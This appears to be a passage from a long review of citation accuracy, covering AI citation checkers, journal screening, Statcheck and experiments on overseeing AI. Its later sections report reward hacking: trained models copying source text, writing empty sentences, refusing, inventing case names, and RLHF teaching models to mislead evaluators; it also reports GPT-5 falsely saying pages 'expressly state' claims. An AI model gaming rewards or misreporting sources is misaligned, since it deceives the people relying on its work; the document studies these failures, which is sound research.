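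The models' explanations could mislead a reviewer. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. One citation attributed a quotation about reading statements in context to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted it and presented a made-up sentence as text from the page. In 92% of the errors GPT-5 missed that involved quotations, the quoted words were not on the page, so an ordinary text search could have caught many of them.

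The right passage may be elsewhere in the same case, so a wrong page number is not always a quotation error in the usual sense. Some altered pages may also have supported the claim by chance. When three legal analysts judged 23 citations from each collection, they agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. The measured detection rates may therefore be slightly too low.

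### Higher scores on invented errors

Li and colleagues report much better results for BibAgent. Their benchmark uses one highly cited recent paper from each of 254 fields. They kept a paper only if several models, answering from memory, failed all ten questions about its contents. A language model then wrote 25 false citations for each paper, and a second model and human experts checked them. The errors include applying a result to the wrong population and presenting correlation as causation.

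With the full text, BibAgent scored between 80% and 100%, depending on the language model it used. The same models scored between 55% and 97% when they read the whole source in one go. But a program passed an item if any of three attempts gave the right verdict and explanation. If a model had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, it would pass 87.5% of the items. An editor doesn't know whether a single attempt is right, or which one to believe if three attempts disagree.

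The main results also don't show how often BibAgent would flag a correct citation (its false positive rate), because all 6,350 test citations are wrong.

When the full text of a source was unavailable, BibAgent used later papers that cite it and scored between 54% and 80%. The same models scored between 2% and 36% when they searched the web for substitutes. This is a large improvement, but the benchmark uses highly cited papers, which have many later papers to consult. The method would often have to abstain on an obscure source.

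Samsonau gives no separate accuracy figure for sciwrite-lint's check of whether a source supports a claim. Samsonau reports that the program detected 98.5% of planted errors, but these were broken citation markers and cross-references, not unsupported claims. A language model reviewed 379 of the program's findings on real papers and judged 14% correct, 60% false and 26% uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from checks of whether references exist, and Samsonau has since improved the matching software.

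Most of these tests use planted errors. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of research benchmarks, contrasts BibAgent's 6,350 artificial errors with a 2024 dataset by Zhang and Abernethy of 250 natural pairs of statements and references. Huang and colleagues also used natural citations, 222 of them from the study by Smith and Cumberledge. Natural errors better represent what an editor will encounter, but people have to find and label them by hand, so these collections are small.

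### Whether newer models do better

Newer models are not always better at checking whether a source supports a claim. In Verma's test, GPT-5 caught many more wrong pages than GPT-4.1, with almost the same rate of false alarms. But GPT-5.4 without extra reasoning caught fewer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.4's detection rate from 48.5% to 59.8% and slightly reduced its false alarms, so it seems more useful than stricter instructions.

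Model size is not a reliable guide to performance either. Samsonau suggests that small models may suit this work, because a large model's knowledge could bias it against a paper with surprising results. But in BibAgent's results, some of the smallest models had the most trouble reading whole papers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, larger Qwen models were better at naming the type of error. A mid-sized one had the best reported score for separating correct citations from incorrect ones, although those scores are unreliable.

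*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested more recent models, including OpenAI's Astra, for a related error, in which a model exaggerates how closely an earlier paper matches a research question. The researchers supplied the papers, and independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 close matches that the models claimed. When the models checked their own claims, they caught 21 of the 26 wrong ones (81%) but also rejected three of the 12 correct ones (a false positive rate of 25%). The sample is very small, but it suggests that newer models can catch many of their own exaggerations if told to check.

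### How often AI-written text is supported

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write reports on questions drawn from a set of 130. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the cited page supported the facts attributed to it in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases.

Newer versions were not consistently better at this either. The rate fell from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6, and from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4, but rose from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% for Sonnet 4.6.

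More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. They suggest that the models lose track of which information came from which source. The rule for assigning citations may also have contributed to the drop, if longer searches led to longer passages that relied on one source.

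*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations in AI agents' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. The source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7% and did not support it in 15.9%. A second judge, Claude Opus, put the unsupported share at 10.6%. Nearly all the citations came from two models, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6.

The share of citations that pass depends heavily on the grading rule. *InsightRAG* (2026), a study of AI-written literature surveys, counts partial support as support. By that rule, 84.1% of the citations in *OpenBioRQ* would pass. Huang and colleagues count partial support as an error, so by their rule only 37.4% would pass. The share also depends on how a study treats missing evidence. *InsightRAG* counts a reference as unsupported if nobody can verify it, and Onweller and colleagues fail any claim that their judge is uncertain about.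 These rules make a paywall or an ambiguous sentence look like an error by the writer.

Error rates for human-written papers vary too. Baethge and Jergas found an error of some kind in 16.9% of medical citations. Cobb and colleagues classed 81.2% of 3,347 citations in psychology journals as accurate, according to Huang and colleagues. Sarol and colleagues found 39% of biomedical citations inaccurate, according to Li and colleagues.

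People graded the human papers, while language models graded most of the AI citations under different rules, so it would be misleading to compare these figures with the lowest AI figures and conclude that AI-written text is several times worse. The closest comparison is probably between the 8.0% of medical citations with major errors and the 10.6% to 15.9% of citations in *OpenBioRQ* that did not support the claim. This comparison suggests that the AI agents did worse, but by much less than the headline rates imply.

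### When experts disagree

A detection rate also depends on the people who decide which citations are bad. If a tenth of their verdicts are wrong, even a perfect checker will appear only 90% accurate.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists who had or were studying for doctorates to check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields. The researchers hid some claims whose correct verdicts they already knew among the rest, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four-fifths of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%. The specialists caught at most 76% of the planted errors, and only 51% if they accepted all the sound claims.

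The specialists did much better when they reviewed disputes. In later rounds, AI agents challenged the existing verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided whether to change them. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy was 90.9%. This improvement came from the specialists and agents together, because the agents had become more capable and supplied evidence that the specialists had previously had to find themselves. *DeepFact* also checked claims against the wider literature, which is harder than checking them against one source.

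In some tests, models judge more claims to be supported than experts do. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims from AI reports. A language model's verdicts matched theirs 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a single citation supported it. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75% and 81% respectively, so unclear writing caused part of the disagreement.

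Programs can also differ from people on claims that are not ambiguous. Two law-trained annotators for *GANDR* agreed on 131 of 148 legal assertions, but the program chose the same verdict as they did, out of four options, on only 45.8% of those 131. It often detected that support was lacking but gave a different verdict on whether the claim was partly supported, unsupported or attached to the wrong source. An editor could use its flags to decide what to read, but should not rely on its verdicts.

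### Whether support checks will become routine

There is a good case that they will. Models already recognise clearly irrelevant sources, the checks cost little, and extra reasoning improves detection. BibAgent processed 45% to 79% less text than the same models did when reading whole papers. In the test by Liu and colleagues, models that anyone can download performed about as well as the best commercial ones, so a journal could check confidential manuscripts on its own computers. People also seem better at settling a dispute with the evidence in front of them than at finding errors alone, so a program could help by showing a reviewer the relevant passage.

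Better models won't solve the problem of access, however. Suppose a biomedical paper cites 50 sources and misrepresents four of them. At the 35% download rate that Mocan and colleagues achieved in biomedicine, a program would obtain 17 or 18 of the sources, including on average 1.4 of the four misrepresented ones. Even a perfect judge would miss the other 2.6. At the 86% rate for computer science, it would miss only about 0.6.

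Authors could close much of this gap, because they should already have the papers they cite. Sciwrite-lint accepts files that an author supplies. A journal could also ask authors to submit the passage they rely on for each important claim. Reviewers would then have less to search for, though someone would still need to check that the passage was genuine and that the rest of the cited paper did not undermine it.

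Cases of partial support will be harder to settle, because the right answer depends partly on what a journal expects. A stronger model can follow a rule more consistently, but an editor still has to decide whether an author may round 278 up to 300, or cite a study of one ward to support a claim about all hospitals. For now, the evidence supports using these programs to flag citations, with a person reading the passage before anyone accuses the author.

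## Whether automated checks reduce errors or move them

A journal can automatically check whether cited works exist much more reliably than whether they support the text. If it adopts only the existence check, fabricated references will become rarer, but whether the total number of errors falls will depend on how authors and reviewers respond.

Someone who audits the journal a year later will probably find that nearly all the remaining errors are quotation errors. These may have been there all along, left over after other errors were removed. Or authors may have replaced flagged references with real papers that do not support the sentences citing them. Reviewers may also have opened fewer sources themselves after seeing that a tool had passed the bibliography. The journal's statistics would look the same in all three cases, even though nobody added an error in the first.

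### An illustration with 1,000 references

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 references, each cited once, four are fabricated and 170 involve quotation errors. The table shows how the total number of errors could change after a check that catches every fabrication. The figure of ten extra errors in the last row is arbitrary.

| What happens | Fabricated references | Quotation errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
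| No check | 4 | 170 | 174 |
| Authors delete the four or replace them with sources that support the text | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Authors replace the four with irrelevant real papers | 0 | 174 | 174 |
| Authors fix the four properly, but reviewers miss ten more quotation errors | 0 | 180 | 180 |

The checker's own records show the same success in the last three rows.

Let *F* be the number of fabricated references that the check removes and *r* the share of them that authors replace with real works that do not support the text. Let *m* be the number of extra quotation errors that reach print because reviewers check less. Then

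change in total errors = *m* − *F*(1 − *r*)

Replacing fabricated references can cancel the benefit of the check but can't raise the total number of errors, because each fabricated reference becomes at most one quotation error. Careless reviewing can raise the total, because the number of quotation errors reviewers miss isn't limited by the number of fabricated references. If authors replace two of the four fabricated references badly, the total falls by two, but it would rise if reviewers also missed three more quotation errors per 1,000 references.

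The two rates come from different fields. The rate of four fabrications per 1,000 is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv in August 2025, which mostly reflects physics, mathematics and computer science. The rate of 170 errors per 1,000 comes from Baethge and Jergas's review of medical journals before 2023. It is per citation rather than per reference, and only about 80 of the 170 errors would be major. Major errors would still outnumber fabrications unless the comparison were off by a factor of 20 or more.

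Hosseini, commenting on the *Lancet* audit for Retraction Watch, called the study "low-hanging fruit" and said the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. That may well be true, but it is not evidence that automated checks move errors elsewhere, because most quotation errors would remain after a perfect existence check even if nobody changed their behaviour.

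### After venues began screening

No study appears to have measured both fabrications and quotation errors at a venue before and after it began screening. The largest audit ends in August 2025, before ICLR announced its policy on hallucinated references that November. GPTZero's chief executive told Fortune (2026) in January that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions during peer review. ICLR has not published a rate for either kind of error since then.

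ACL requires authors to confirm both "the existence and relevance" of every source they cite, but its final check looked for references to works that do not exist. The conference reported more than 100 papers with such references and gave no figure for citations that do not support the text.

Rejecting a paper for a fabricated reference also complicates the count of errors. At the rate in the illustration, a paper with 50 references contains eight or nine quotation errors, and rejecting it removes these from the proceedings along with the fabrication. They may then appear wherever the authors publish next, so rejection would improve the proceedings without necessarily improving the literature as a whole.

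In March, Retraction Watch (2026) reported that a librarian had found that 12 of the 14 references in a *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article did not exist. The author said the list was a mistake and supplied another, which also contained nonexistent sources. The sources on a third list were real. An existence check would have caught the second list and passed the third, but it would not have shown whether the works on the third list support the article. That is reasonable to ask when an author has changed almost the whole bibliography after writing the text.

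Other authors, including those who wrote the retracted *PNAS* commentary, said they had started from real sources. Replacing the faulty references with those sources would have removed an error. The Hong Kong fertility study's senior author promised a correct version within days and said the paper's content was not fabricated, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). The journal retracted the paper the following month.

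These are notorious cases, so they can't show how often authors replace a bad reference with an irrelevant one. Most people who receive a flag before publication fix the entry privately, and only they know what they changed.

An author who asks a language model for a replacement reference may get a well-known paper on roughly the right subject. Rao and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Between 40% and 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. A famous paper like this can be a good source, but it is also the kind of reference that a reviewer is least likely to question.

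Publishers have started to look for irrelevant references too. Samsonau lists a Springer Nature tool that sorts references into relevant and irrelevant. Such a tool could catch a paper on volcanoes cited in the nurses' study, but it would probably accept a study of nurses' sleepiness cited for the sentence about medication errors.

### Better models can produce the same pattern

Fabricated references may fall after a venue starts screening because language models have improved, even if the screening has no effect. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding was that ChatGPT had invented 55% of its references in 2023. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. A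 conference that began screening in 2026 could easily mistake this improvement for an effect of its screening.

Better models could also replace fabrications with quotation errors, even if no one is trying to get past a check. A model that searches the web will often cite a real page where an older model would have invented one. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, nearly all the leading models' links worked, but the cited pages often didn't support the claims attached to them. If authors switch from older models to these, an auditor would see fewer fabrications and perhaps more unsupported citations. The auditor would see the same pattern if authors had swapped flagged references for irrelevant ones.

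The total number of bad citations depends on how many papers are published as well as on the error rate. Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited nonexistent works had published much less than comparable authors before 2023 but had caught up by 2025. Relative to comparable authors, their output grew by a factor of 1.93 on arXiv and 3.13 on SSRN. If the least careful authors publish twice as much, the number of bad citations can rise even while the share of bad citations in each paper falls.

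### Statcheck reduced the errors it looks for

Psychology journals provide more detailed evidence of what happens when a venue adopts an automated check. Psychologists usually report a statistical test with a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a *p* value. The *p* value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the *p* value, so a program called statcheck can recalculate it.

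Suppose a paper reports *t*(28) = 1.90, *p* = 0.04. The program Statcheck calculates *p* as about 0.07 and flags the result. The mismatch is serious because researchers conventionally call a result significant only if *p* is below 0.05. Before journals adopted Statcheck, about one psychology paper in eight contained a mismatch that might have changed a conclusion.

*Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared two journals that had adopted statcheck, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan and examined more than 147,000 statistics from over 7,000 articles. Both inconsistencies overall and the serious ones, which change whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level, fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.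 The researchers call this "preliminary support" for the program.

This is better evidence than anything available for references because the control journals allow for the possibility that reporting improved everywhere. But there were only two journals on each side, and they weren't randomly assigned. A journal that adopts statcheck may also be trying to improve its statistics in other ways.

The study measured whether the reported numbers agree with each other, not whether they are correct. If the test statistic contains the typing error, an author can clear the flag by changing a correct *p* value to match it. Statcheck also can't interpret *p* values that researchers have properly adjusted for running many tests, so it tends to flag papers that make the adjustment and pass papers that omit a necessary one. An author could therefore clear a flag by removing a proper adjustment, and the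 study would count that as an improvement.

Probably few authors did this. Someone who has made a copying mistake can usually find the right number in the output of their statistics software, so the honest correction is also the easiest. The same is true for an author whose reference manager has garbled a real source. But an author who took an invented reference from a chatbot may have no source to go back to, and citing any real paper with a suitable title is easier than finding one that supports the sentence. Statcheck is therefore good evidence that an existence check would reduce fabrications, but weaker evidence that total errors would fall by as much.

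### Tortured phrases and plagiarism software

Plagiarism software seems to have led some writers to disguise copied text. The software looks for passages that match earlier texts, so a writer can avoid a match by changing the words of a copied passage. *Tortured phrases* (2021), by Cabanac and colleagues, described papers in which odd synonyms had replaced standard technical terms. One paper had "work process motor" instead of "workflow engine".

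The team found the first examples by chance and used them to find others. In May 2021 they searched the full text of papers in Dimensions, an academic search engine, for 30 such phrases. People have continued to find papers containing them. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 papers from three conference proceedings after someone flagged such phrases. One paper mentioned "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", apparently meaning smart grids and smart homes.

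*From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an essay on questionable papers about data visualisation, attributes the phrases to paraphrasing tools that writers use to escape plagiarism detection. If so, detection software led these writers to keep copying, but in wording that the software could not match and readers could not understand.

This adaptation is only apparent, because investigators can't tell from a strange phrase why someone used it. They also don't know how much plagiarism the software prevented, because they can count the clumsy disguises that reached print but not the writers who decided not to copy. Total plagiarism may have fallen even though some of it took a new form.

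Cabanac and colleagues then used the new form of the error as a clue. Their Problematic Paper Screener searches the literature for known tortured phrases and passes suspect papers to a person. The essay on visualisation quotes so many of these phrases that its author expected the screener to flag it and a person to clear it. In this case, moving the error made it more visible, because "savvy lattices" is easier to notice than a well-written stolen paragraph.

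Evasion may be harder to detect in references, because a real paper on the right subject looks like any other reference, and current language models can paraphrase a passage without leaving odd phrases behind. The comparison fits paper mills best, since they produce papers in bulk, intend to deceive, and can run free checkers on their own bibliographies before submitting. It fits careless authors poorly, because those who don't know a reference is false aren't trying to hide it.

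### Whether reviewers check less

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave participants a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and did worse at monitoring than participants without it. Some also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted accurate instruments.

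The experiment is a warning for bibliography checkers, but the cockpit aid was supposed to report the same events that the participants were watching for. An existence check does not test whether sources support the text, so a reviewer would have to mistake one kind of check for the other to rely on it in the same way. That mistake could be more likely if the result reads "References verified" than if it reads "all 50 cited works exist; nobody has checked what they say".

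There is less evidence about peer review. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* summarises an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reviewers worked with ChatGPT. The reviewers found the task less mentally demanding, but they did not finish significantly faster or write significantly better reviews. The paper also cites Russo and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted reviewing can influence scores and acceptance decisions. Neither result shows whether reviewers opened fewer sources.

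The interviews and survey in the same paper suggest that reviewers would hand over checks of background citations first. One interviewee wanted to personally check the papers critical to a manuscript's argument but was happy to leave background citations to AI. In the survey of 203 reviewers, the odds of wanting to give AI more control were roughly half as high for citations of methods, theory and criticism as for background citations. Those odds roughly tripled with each extra point on the scale of confidence in AI.

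Leaving background citations to an automated tool would lose little, since reviewers seldom check them. The danger is that reviewers would also rely on the tool for the few citations that a paper's argument depends on, which they are more likely to check themselves.

Reviewers in the survey who trusted citations more also reported checking more of them, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 1.4 times the odds of more thorough checking. This may only mean that people who value citations both trust and read them, but it suggests that greater trust need not make reviewers careless.

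A check could also weaken reviewing if authors use it to remove fabricated references before submission, because reviewers would lose a warning sign while the paper's other problems remained. Interviewees said they usually begin by trusting a paper's citations, and one said that finding a mistake would change their view of the whole paper. Fabricated references do tend to accompany other problems, which is probably why arXiv's moderators reject a disproportionate share of the papers that contain them. A venue can preserve the warning sign by running its own check on the first version it receives and giving reviewers the results.

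When a manuscript arrives at *The Lancet*, software flags references that it cannot find in databases. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor, told 林 in *追问“幽灵文献”* (2026) that such tools only assist, because they cannot reliably recognise highly realistic invented references. Editors still read manuscripts in detail and investigate references that raise doubts. Nobody has measured whether they read as closely when the software flags nothing.

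### The case for checking anyway

Automatically checking that each cited source exists could eliminate almost all fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues, who are pessimistic about detecting misrepresented sources, still expect automated tools to reduce fabricated references substantially if publishers adopt them. Four errors in 174 is a small share, but a reader who doubts a fabricated reference can't settle the matter by opening the source, as they could with an ordinary citation. They can only search for something that doesn't exist, and the false entry may spread to indexes and other bibliographies.

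For the same reason, an irrelevant real reference can be better than an invented one. Once an author replaces an invented reference with a real paper, a reader or a program has a source to compare with the sentence that cites it. The models in Verma's experiment caught nearly all citations to completely unrelated court cases, so an existence check followed by a support check could catch many of the worst replacements. It would do less well with papers on nearly the right subject, which could mislead hurried readers more than a title they can't find.

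A flag may also prompt authors to reread their sources. Suppose authors fixing the four fabricated references in the illustration also reread some of their other sources and correct five of the 170 quotation errors. The total falls by nine, and five of those errors are ones the check could not detect. Even a modest effect of this kind would outweigh the worst possible outcome from replacement. The effect is most likely when authors run the check themselves while they can still change the text, and least likely when they receive a list of faulty entries the night before a deadline.

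Automation could also let reviewers spend their time on harder questions. Asked in the survey which tools would help them verify citations, 72 of the 203 reviewers wanted help finding the exact passage that supports a claim, and 15 wanted a check that the cited work exists. Most of those who answered would apparently use a tool to read sources more efficiently rather than to avoid reading them.

Making the work easier did not produce better reviews in Chen's experiment, which is a reason not to count on this benefit. Reviewers may also learn less if they see only extracted passages, since one interviewee opened cited papers mainly to learn about the research. But few of the reviewers seemed worried about this, since only three of the 203 mentioned that reliance on AI might erode researchers' skills.

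On the present evidence, an existence check probably lowers the total number of errors slightly. Experience with Statcheck shows that authors fix simple, mechanical errors when a journal points them out, and at least some flagged references correspond to a real source. The main risk is that reviewers or editors treat a clean bibliography as proof of careful scholarship, because a small drop in their attention could let through more errors than the check removes.

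### How to find out

Counting all errors before and after a check would be a poor way to tell whether it reduces errors or moves them. To distinguish a rate of 174 per 1,000 from one of 170, researchers would need about 140,000 references from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Baethge and Jergas pooled less than a quarter of that number from four decades of studies. Software could check all 280,000 references for a few thousand dollars at the cost that He and colleagues estimate. But as writing styles changed, a shift of less than half a percentage point in the software's error rate could hide the whole effect or create a false one.

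Following the flagged references would take far less work. A conference already has the original manuscript, the list of confirmed fabrications and the version the authors eventually submit, so someone could read the source that replaced each fabrication and record whether it supports the sentence that cites it. With 200 replacements, the estimate of *r* would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. This work could start with the papers that ACL rejected, if their authors resubmit them.

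Zhao and colleagues nearly assembled such a collection when they tracked bioRxiv papers through to journal publication. They counted the references that remained but didn't report what replaced the others. Comparing the two versions of each paper would show whether its authors had deleted the sentence that a removed reference supported, found a proper source or cited something irrelevant.

Measuring the effect on reviewers would take an experiment. Researchers could plant quotation errors in manuscripts and tell a random half of the reviewers that software had confirmed every cited work exists. If reviewers normally found 30% of the planted errors and the message reduced that to 20%, about 300 chances to find an error in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference, though the study would need somewhat more if each reviewer saw several errors. A third group could receive the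 same message with a warning that nobody has checked whether the sources support the text.

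## What experiments on overseeing AI add

Most of the bad references described so far seem to come from carelessness, so a checker's detection rate on one batch is a reasonable guide to its rate on the next. Training an AI system against a checker can change this. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers, scores each one (the score is called the reward) and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score comes from a checker, training reduces only the errors that the checker catches. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

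Suppose a model's work contains 100 citations to irrelevant sources and 100 that overstate what a relevant source says. A checker catches 95 of the irrelevant sources and 40 of the overstatements, a detection rate of 67.5%. If the errors are careless, the next batch should give a similar rate. But suppose the developer trains the model on the work that passed, and its new errors have the same mix as the 65 the checker missed: 5 irrelevant sources and 60 overstatements. The same checker would detect only 44% of them.

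The evidence on references suggests that a check that takes little effort can remove the errors it targets, but that passing it is only weak evidence that other, more numerous errors are absent. Experiments on AI oversight show how far this holds when training or argument selects for errors that pass the check.

### Quotations that are always genuine

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model trained to answer questions using web pages and to give a quotation with each answer. Software could restrict the quotation to words that appeared in the page, which built an existence check into the writing process. Paid raters then did the support check. They saw the question, the answer, the quotation and the page's title, and judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to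 establish it.

The comparison conditions show that a genuine quotation can fail to support even a correct answer. Raters judged correct answers to a standard set of questions, each paired with text from the right Wikipedia article, so every quotation would have passed an existence check. Raters accepted 3.5% of the pairs when software picked a sentence at random, 19.1% with the article's first sentence, 51.3% with the sentence whose wording was closest to the question and answer, and 83.5% with a passage that human annotators had chosen.

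GopherCite's best version scored 80.0% on these questions and 66.9% on questions that needed an explanation. Those scores rose to about 90% and 80% when it left unanswered the 30% of questions it was least likely to answer well.

However, an answer could be supported by its source and still be false. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and cited the company's slogan. The task favored such answers because it required a supporting quote, and few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

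During training, a program called a reward model stood in for the raters. Like them, it received the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it could not detect whether the next paragraph withdrew the claim. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent cherry-picking. Their results support the lesson from references and also show that passing a support check was weak evidence that an answer was true.

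### What a citation reward measures

More recent systems use a language model to score citations during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward with two parts. The first part checks whether cited sources exist, by measuring the share of cited identifiers that match a passage in the system's store of sources. An answer that cites nothing gets zero for this part. For the second part, a language model compares each claim with the cited passages and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

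*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines scores for the content and the structure of citations in a similar way:

reward = 0.6 × support score + 0.4 × format score

An answer with perfectly formatted citations that support none of its claims would still score 0.4 out of 1. The judge's instructions also describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to the source passage, so the safest way to get full marks is to copy the passage.

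Neither formula measures whether the passage fairly represents its source, whether the source is reliable or whether better studies disagree with it. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a more demanding reward that breaks a complicated question into single facts, requires cited web content for each and checks that the facts connect to the final answer. This could catch an answer whose citations are each sound but together don't support its conclusion.

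*ATTRICITE* (2026) shows a model a passage from a published paper with the citation removed, and rewards the model only if it finds the work the author cited. This is easy to score and doesn't require judging whether the work supports the passage. But about one human citation in twelve seriously misrepresents its source, so the reward would sometimes teach the model to reproduce a bad citation.

A reward based on whether sources support claims depends on the model acting as judge. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) wrote a report with many deliberately bad citations and had eight models judge its 624 pairs of claims and sources. A person had reviewed the answer key. In the report, 98.4% of the links worked and 79.3% of the sources were relevant, but only 18.4% supported the claim.

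The eight models' scores for judging whether a source supports a claim were too close to rank the models, and the most expensive models were not consistently better. But models with similar scores differed considerably in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones. An editor can allow for a checker's leniency, but a model trained to satisfy a lenient checker could learn to produce the kinds of bad citations the checker accepts. Leung and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

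### How models satisfy the reward

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that when a legal model's reward encouraged it to cite cases, the number of strings that looked like citations rose about tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer. Software found 12 case names in one set of 84 answers, and all 12 passed a test of their structure. *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times, and *Bowers v. Hardy* resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The paper does not report how many were invented, because that would require searching a case database. The reward did not include such a search, so it could not distinguish real cases from invented ones.

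A reward for support can fail too. In Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), *Copying Is Not Grounding*, models received several passages and wrote long answers to questions. The reward was the share of sentences that an automated checker found the passages to support. Copied sentences nearly always pass such a check. If *s*ₐ is the share of the model's own sentences that pass, *s*꜀ the share of copied sentences that pass and *ρ* the share of all sentences that are copied, the reward is

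*R* = *s*ₐ + *ρ*(*s*꜀ − *s*ₐ)

Suppose 80% of the model's own sentences and 95% of copied sentences pass. If the model raises the share of copied sentences from 40% to 70%, its reward rises from 0.86 to 0.905, although its own sentences are no more reliable.

The table shows what one model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned under this reward. An empty sentence is one the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text.

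| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

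Every trained version scored higher than the original model but included fewer of the expected answers. Penalising copying mostly led the model to write empty sentences and refuse to answer. Training caused this displacement from one fault to others, and it is better documented than any displacement among authors because the researchers also measured the faults they did not penalise.

Pham and colleagues then changed the reward. A sentence earned credit only if the model had written it rather than copied it, if it said more than the question did, and if the passages supported it. They also scored each sentence separately, because the usual method gives every sentence in an answer the same credit and so encourages copied sentences almost as often as good original ones.

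They tested the new reward on 20 combinations of models and question sets. In the median case, the error rate of the model's own sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported sentences it wrote rose by 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals did not increase noticeably in any of the 20. This result weakens the pessimistic reading of the evidence on references, since designers can avoid displacement if they know where errors are likely to move and measure them there. But the gains were limited, as two language models that compared whole answers rated the new ones about equal to the original model's.

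### Whether rewards explain invented references

These experiments used rewards designed for citations or support, so they do not show why ordinary chatbots invent references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for signs that training had taught chatbots to invent references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

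Naboulsi preregistered the study and compared 12 versions of three models at successive stages of training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and later adjust it using preferences or rewards. Each version answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine, with and without a request for citations.

In the versions trained beyond the base stage, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated reference from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer raised it only to about 45%, so length was not the main reason. In the base versions, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to 1%, but they seldom cited anything. When Naboulsi added three more versions, the increase in the further-trained versions stayed about the same, but one new base version also invented more references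 when asked to cite.

Two findings count against rewards as the main cause of the increase in fabrication. Most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before the stages that use preferences or rewards. Fabrication also did not rise fastest on questions about obscure works, although Naboulsi had predicted it would because the incentive to invent a source is strongest there.

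Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that the models may simply have learned to follow instructions to cite. The study supports the view that demanding references can lead models to invent them, but it leaves open whether these errors are accidental or reinforced by training. To settle this, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the rate of fabrication changes too.

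### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model usually predicts which answers people would prefer.

In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in three minutes. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. They judged work from the model before and after training, without knowing which was which.

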